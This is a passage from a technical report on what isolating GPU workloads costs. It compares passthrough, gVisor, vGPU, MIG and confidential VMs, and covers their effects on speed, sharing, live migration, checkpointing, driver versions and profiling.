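Isolation could cause a much larger slowdown in large training jobs, which run on many servers. Gershon and colleagues measured communication among 1,024 GPUs in ordinary virtual machines. For large messages, speeds reached 20 to 30 gigabytes per second when the GPUs could exchange data directly through their network cards. When data had to pass through the processor's memory instead, speeds levelled off at about 6 gigabytes per second.

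Confidential mode blocked the direct route in Asad and Grunseid's set-up, so the data would have to take the longer path and also be encrypted. IBM's figures suggest that communication between servers could become three to five times slower, not counting the time encryption adds. The delay to training depends on how much of the communication can happen while the GPUs are computing.

### Estimating the cost of a particular job

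A team can roughly estimate its own slowdown by doing a short run on an ordinary server and recording how often the GPUs wait for the processor, how many bytes cross to the GPU and between GPUs, and how many commands each step needs. A language model that stays in GPU memory and answers many long requests at once should lose little speed under any of these arrangements, provided that its serving software suits confidential mode. Jobs that process large images, load a different model every few seconds or constantly exchange small messages are likely to lose much more. Even a week spent tuning these jobs may cost less than buying extra GPUs.

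The estimate is least reliable for choosing between types of isolation, because none of these studies ran the same job on a bare server, in gVisor, in an ordinary virtual machine and in a confidential one. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether gVisor is faster than a tuned virtual machine for GPU work, or by how much. gVisor's developers could supply the missing gVisor measurements by publishing the speed of a few standard training jobs with and without their sandbox.

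The most serious gap in the evidence is confidential training across several servers, because it affects the companies with the most valuable weights. Customers who run short jobs also need to know how long a confidential VM takes to start and pass attestation, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. For public services, the slowest requests matter as well as the typical ones, but Wang and colleagues report only averages and medians.

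The direct encrypted link between processor and GPU could make many current figures obsolete. It should help most with loading models and with the direct route between servers, if the network cards support it too. Encryption would still slow traffic between GPUs, so the 11% to 24% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for training would probably remain.

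## What isolation costs in flexibility

Isolation makes some tasks impossible, no matter how much hardware a team buys. An operator may be unable to move a job off a server that needs repairs, and a researcher may be unable to use a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time. Suppliers' lists of unsupported features are the best evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's limitations.

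### Idle GPUs

With passthrough, the guest's driver sends work directly to the card, bypassing the hypervisor. The hypervisor therefore cannot pause this work to give another guest a turn, as it does with processor cores. The card belongs to one virtual machine until that machine stops, and the customer pays for the whole card.

Much of that capacity may go unused. Bitchebe and Balmau found that utilization of their eight GPUs during training ranged from 18% for speech recognition in the virtual machine to 62% for object detection on the bare server.

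Suppose 24 customers each have a job that needs a third of an A100's computing power and memory. Bitchebe and Balmau put the lowest price of an AWS server with eight A100s at $32.77 an hour, or about $4.10 per GPU.

| How the jobs use the cards | GPUs needed | Average use | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole card per job | 24 | 33% | $98.31 |
| MIG partitions | 12 | 67% | $49.16 |
| Perfect sharing | 8 | 100% | $32.77 |

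Giving each job a whole card costs about $47,000 more over a 30-day month than perfect sharing would. MIG saves only part of that because it divides an A100's computing units into seven slices. Each job needs a third of a card, and two slices are slightly less than that, so each job takes three slices and only two jobs fit on a card.

MIG also exposes the customers to leaks between partitions. If one customer owns three of the jobs, it is better to run them as containers in a single virtual machine and let them take turns on its GPU. The boundary between those jobs is then weaker, but no other customer shares the GPU.

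Other forms of isolation limit sharing further. gVisor does not expose the device files that MIG mainly uses. NVIDIA's vGPU software must be able to reach a licence server, according to *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, a guide for the open-source cloud platform Cozystack. Confidential mode supports neither MIG nor Multi-Process Service (NVIDIA, 2025). Programs inside one confidential VM can still share a card, but the number of secure copy channels limits how many can use it at once.

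Passthrough also prevents operators from allocating guests more memory in total than the server has, a practice AWS uses with its microVMs. The limit can be even tighter on confidential servers. NVIDIA warns that with older versions of QEMU, the host needs twice as much memory as it can allocate to its virtual machines.

### Moving a running job

A hypervisor moves an ordinary virtual machine while it runs by copying the guest's memory to a new host, then recopying any pages that have changed since. It pauses the guest only to copy the last few pages. A passed-through GPU interferes with this process because it changes the guest's memory by DMA, which the hypervisor normally does not detect. The GPU also holds much of the job's state in its own memory and registers, which the hypervisor cannot read.

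Virtual GPUs are easier to move because the hypervisor's software helps manage them. *Seamless Transitions* (2025), a review of live migration, reports that NVIDIA's vGPU software supports it and that Windows Server 2025 does too, although users have had difficulties. A research system for Intel's virtual GPUs paused Linux guests for only 119 milliseconds on average, but it could not start until the GPU had finished its current task, which makes it impractical for long jobs. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software R595 Known Issues* warns that moving several vGPU guests between XenServer 9 hosts might fail.

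Google Cloud stops virtual machines with GPUs whenever it maintains the host, instead of moving them to another one. This typically happens once every two weeks, usually with an hour's notice. The customer loses any data left on the host's local SSDs.

Most of Google's confidential VMs also have to stop during maintenance. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* lists two exceptions, both machine types that use AMD's older SEV technology, which lacks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. A customer who wants encrypted memory without interruptions therefore has to accept this weaker technology.

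An operator who cannot move guests has to stop customers' jobs to update the hypervisor, and so may be tempted to postpone fixing a security flaw such as Januscape.

### What checkpoints restore

Operators can instead save a job, stop it and restart it elsewhere. Teams that train very large models need to be able to do this anyway. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, so a planned stop every two weeks would add little disruption. Stopping is a bigger problem for a small job whose author never wrote code to save its progress.

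CRIU, an open-source tool, can save an entire running Linux program without the program's help. In early 2024 it still could not handle GPUs, and every attempt to do so in *CRIU* (2024), a study of the tool for scientific computing, failed. A year later, *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) described a version that could handle GPUs, including NVIDIA cards.

1. The driver blocks new GPU commands and waits for current ones to finish.
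2. CRIU freezes the part of the program that runs on the processor.
3. The driver copies the GPU's memory into main memory and releases the card.
4. CRIU writes everything to disk.

Restoring the program reverses the process. For a job training an eight-billion-weight Llama model on one H100, saving took 77 seconds and restoring took 39. The new server had to have the same type and number of GPUs, in the same order, so a job saved on four A100s could not restart on a server with eight. The method did not work for jobs that ran across several servers, because NVIDIA's tool did not yet support the library that their GPUs normally use to communicate.

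Checkpointing tools have improved quickly. *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* reports that a research system saves the state of GPU jobs in 72% less time than NVIDIA's tool. In June 2026, NVIDIA released a stable checkpointing tool for Dynamo, its software for serving language models. Photoroom's *How we cut GPU cold starts from minutes to seconds* describes using memory checkpoints to start new copies of a service without loading and preparing the model each time.

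With passthrough, though, the driver runs inside the guest, so the cloud provider cannot use these tools from the host and the customer has to save the job instead.

Confidential mode supports neither checkpointing nor live migration. A customer who tried got the error "operation not supported", and a reply in *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that neither works. According to the reply, a malicious owner could move a customer's data to a machine of their own. Safe migration would require checking the new machine's attestation before sending it anything readable.

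### GPUs that work together

A guest with several GPUs needs the server's wiring layout and its own share of the links between the cards. If it trains across servers, its GPUs should also be able to send data directly to a network card, so the operator has to give the guest all or part of one. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (Belkhiri and Dagenais, 2026) describes SR-IOV, a hardware feature that lets one device appear as several, so that each virtual machine can have its own. The IOMMU must also permit transfers between the GPU and the network card. If the operator sends this traffic through the IOMMU, the hardware can check every transfer, but the data may take a longer path. If the two devices exchange data behind a shared bridge instead, they are in one IOMMU group and have to go to the same guest.

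gVisor is more restrictive. Besides the lack of RDMA on Google Cloud, gVisor's *TPU Support* covers only TPU configurations that fit in one virtual machine.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists what works in the company's design for confidential containers, which runs Kubernetes jobs in encrypted virtual machines.

| GPU | One GPU | Several GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Supported | Supported in a special mode, with unencrypted links between cards |
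| B200 | Supported | Supported, with encrypted links |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Supported | Not listed |

NVIDIA supports more configurations than it did in August 2025, when it allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. But its container design requires the operator to switch every GPU in the server to confidential mode and give them all to one virtual machine. Two customers therefore cannot each take four of a server's eight GPUs, and an operator cannot use half of them for ordinary jobs. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing company, writes that Blackwell servers can run confidential jobs on one, two, four or eight GPUs. The hardware may be more flexible than NVIDIA's container design, so a buyer should ask whether a provider uses that design.

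In confidential mode, a GPU still cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so jobs that need more than one server have to send data between them by a slower path. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, separate processes also cannot share GPU memory through CUDA's usual functions, so some programs will not run without changes.

### Packages and driver versions

Without internet access, a researcher cannot install a missing library during an experiment. Programs that download a dataset or a pretrained model the first time they run also fail, sometimes hours after they start. The researcher has to find all these downloads beforehand, including those made by other people's libraries.

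Researchers can choose their GPU driver in an ordinary virtual machine, but not in gVisor. Google Cloud supports gVisor with only the latest and the default driver for each release of its Kubernetes service, so someone who wants to repeat last year's experiment with last year's driver may have to run it elsewhere.

Confidential mode is even stricter. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the combinations of card, firmware and driver that work. A program built with a newer version of CUDA can often run on an older driver, but NVIDIA does not support this in confidential mode. A Hopper server with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This is inconvenient if an update causes problems, but it may stop an attacker from restoring firmware with a known flaw.

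### Profiling, debugging and remote login

Researchers have few profilers for virtual GPUs. In 2024, Belkhiri and Dagenais compared seven research tools and found that none supported virtual GPUs, although NVIDIA's Nsight Systems did. Newer tools may support them. Their own profiler collects data on the host and needs nothing installed in the guest, but it works only with Intel's virtual GPUs and requires access to the host, which cloud customers don't have.

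A customer has the same difficulty with gVisor. When a GPU program fails, a gVisor tool can list the commands that gVisor does not support. For harder problems, gVisor's developers suggest building a modified NVIDIA driver that prints extra messages and installing it on the host, which only the operator can do.

Confidential mode blocks Nsight, and NVIDIA warns that CUDA's usual function for timing GPU work is inaccurate there. This makes it hard to investigate slowdowns that occur only in confidential mode, such as the blocking copy that reduced throughput by a third on some Blackwell servers. Restarting the driver can also be a problem, because the driver destroys the keys it shares with the card when it exits, and the card must reset before they can establish new ones.

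Remote login undermines attestation, because an administrator who logs in after startup could replace the attested software or copy the data unnoticed. Apple therefore gives administrators no access to its running servers, and NVIDIA's confidential containers run on a "distroless" guest, a minimal system that normally has no command shell or package manager.

A company that only wants to keep its cloud provider out can reasonably leave a login for its own engineers. If it promises its users that nobody can read their data, it has to remove that login, and its engineers must then decide in advance what information they will need when something breaks.

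### What the usual remedies reopen

| Remedy | What it gives back | What it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| A local mirror, which is an internal copy of public packages | Installing software without the internet | Malicious packages that the mirror has copied; a way out, if it fetches missing packages on request |
| A prebuilt image with all the software inside | A job that starts without downloads | Old flaws, if nobody rebuilds the image; attacks on the build step, which needs a network |
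| A snapshot of a running job | A quick restart, sometimes on another server | Theft of everything that was in memory |
| A test copy with dummy data and full access | Profilers, debuggers and remote login | Very little, provided that it holds no real data or credentials |

A mirror is safest if an administrator decides what goes into it and jobs can only read from it. If the mirror contacts the internet whenever a job requests an unknown package, it can become a way out of the isolated environment, like the internal service in OpenAI's July incident.

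Snapshots need the same protection as the model. In Stoyanov and colleagues' tests, GPU memory, which includes the weights, made up more than 90% of a large model's snapshot. A snapshot of a running service may also contain users' questions and access tokens. Copies restored from the same snapshot can generate identical encryption keys unless their software collects fresh randomness first.

The tool that restores the snapshot may also weaken the boundary. To restore a job, NVIDIA's *ChReK*, a checkpointing tool for Kubernetes, needs privileged pods, whose containers have extensive rights over the host. NVIDIA's documentation advises against using it for security-sensitive work without a proper risk assessment. An operator should not grant those rights on a server that runs strangers' code.

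The best way to debug an isolated workload is to use a test copy with dummy data, which the Double Blind Evals protocol includes. This does not help with errors that occur only with the real data.

### Teams that accepted weaker isolation

Some teams have given up part of their isolation because it was too much trouble. TIRA moved from virtual machines to Docker, and AVERI decided to let some of Google's hidden code run unchecked.

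Both decisions were deliberate, and the teams described them openly. An engineer who opens a firewall for an afternoon and forgets to close it is unlikely to report it, so two cases cannot show how common such lapses are. They do show that people can weaken a boundary because it is inconvenient, even without an attacker, which is a good reason to choose isolation they can work with every day.

### Have microVMs and better tools solved the problem?

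Supporters of stronger isolation reply that most of these complaints are out of date, and they are largely right about jobs that need only a CPU. A microVM has a complete Linux kernel, so programs rarely need changes. gVisor supports fewer system calls, but its developers say that most of the missing ones have supported alternatives and that common software switches to these automatically. Tencent's test results support this.

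Isolation limits flexibility much more for GPU jobs. Neither Firecracker nor Google Cloud's microVMs can use a GPU, so many teams running these jobs need larger virtual machines or gVisor. Checkpointing has improved greatly since 2024, but it does not let customers share a GPU that is passed through to a virtual machine, or let a provider move a running job without the customer noticing.

Confidential mode has the most restrictions, though some may be lifted. NVIDIA describes the one-GPU limit in its basic confidential mode as a matter of implementation, and the person who replied on the forum treated the question about checkpointing as a feature request. But NVIDIA attributes the blocking of profilers to confidential computing itself. A profiler that showed the host what the GPU was doing would reveal part of what the customer is paying to hide, so teams that choose confidential VMs should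 plan to do most of their debugging elsewhere.
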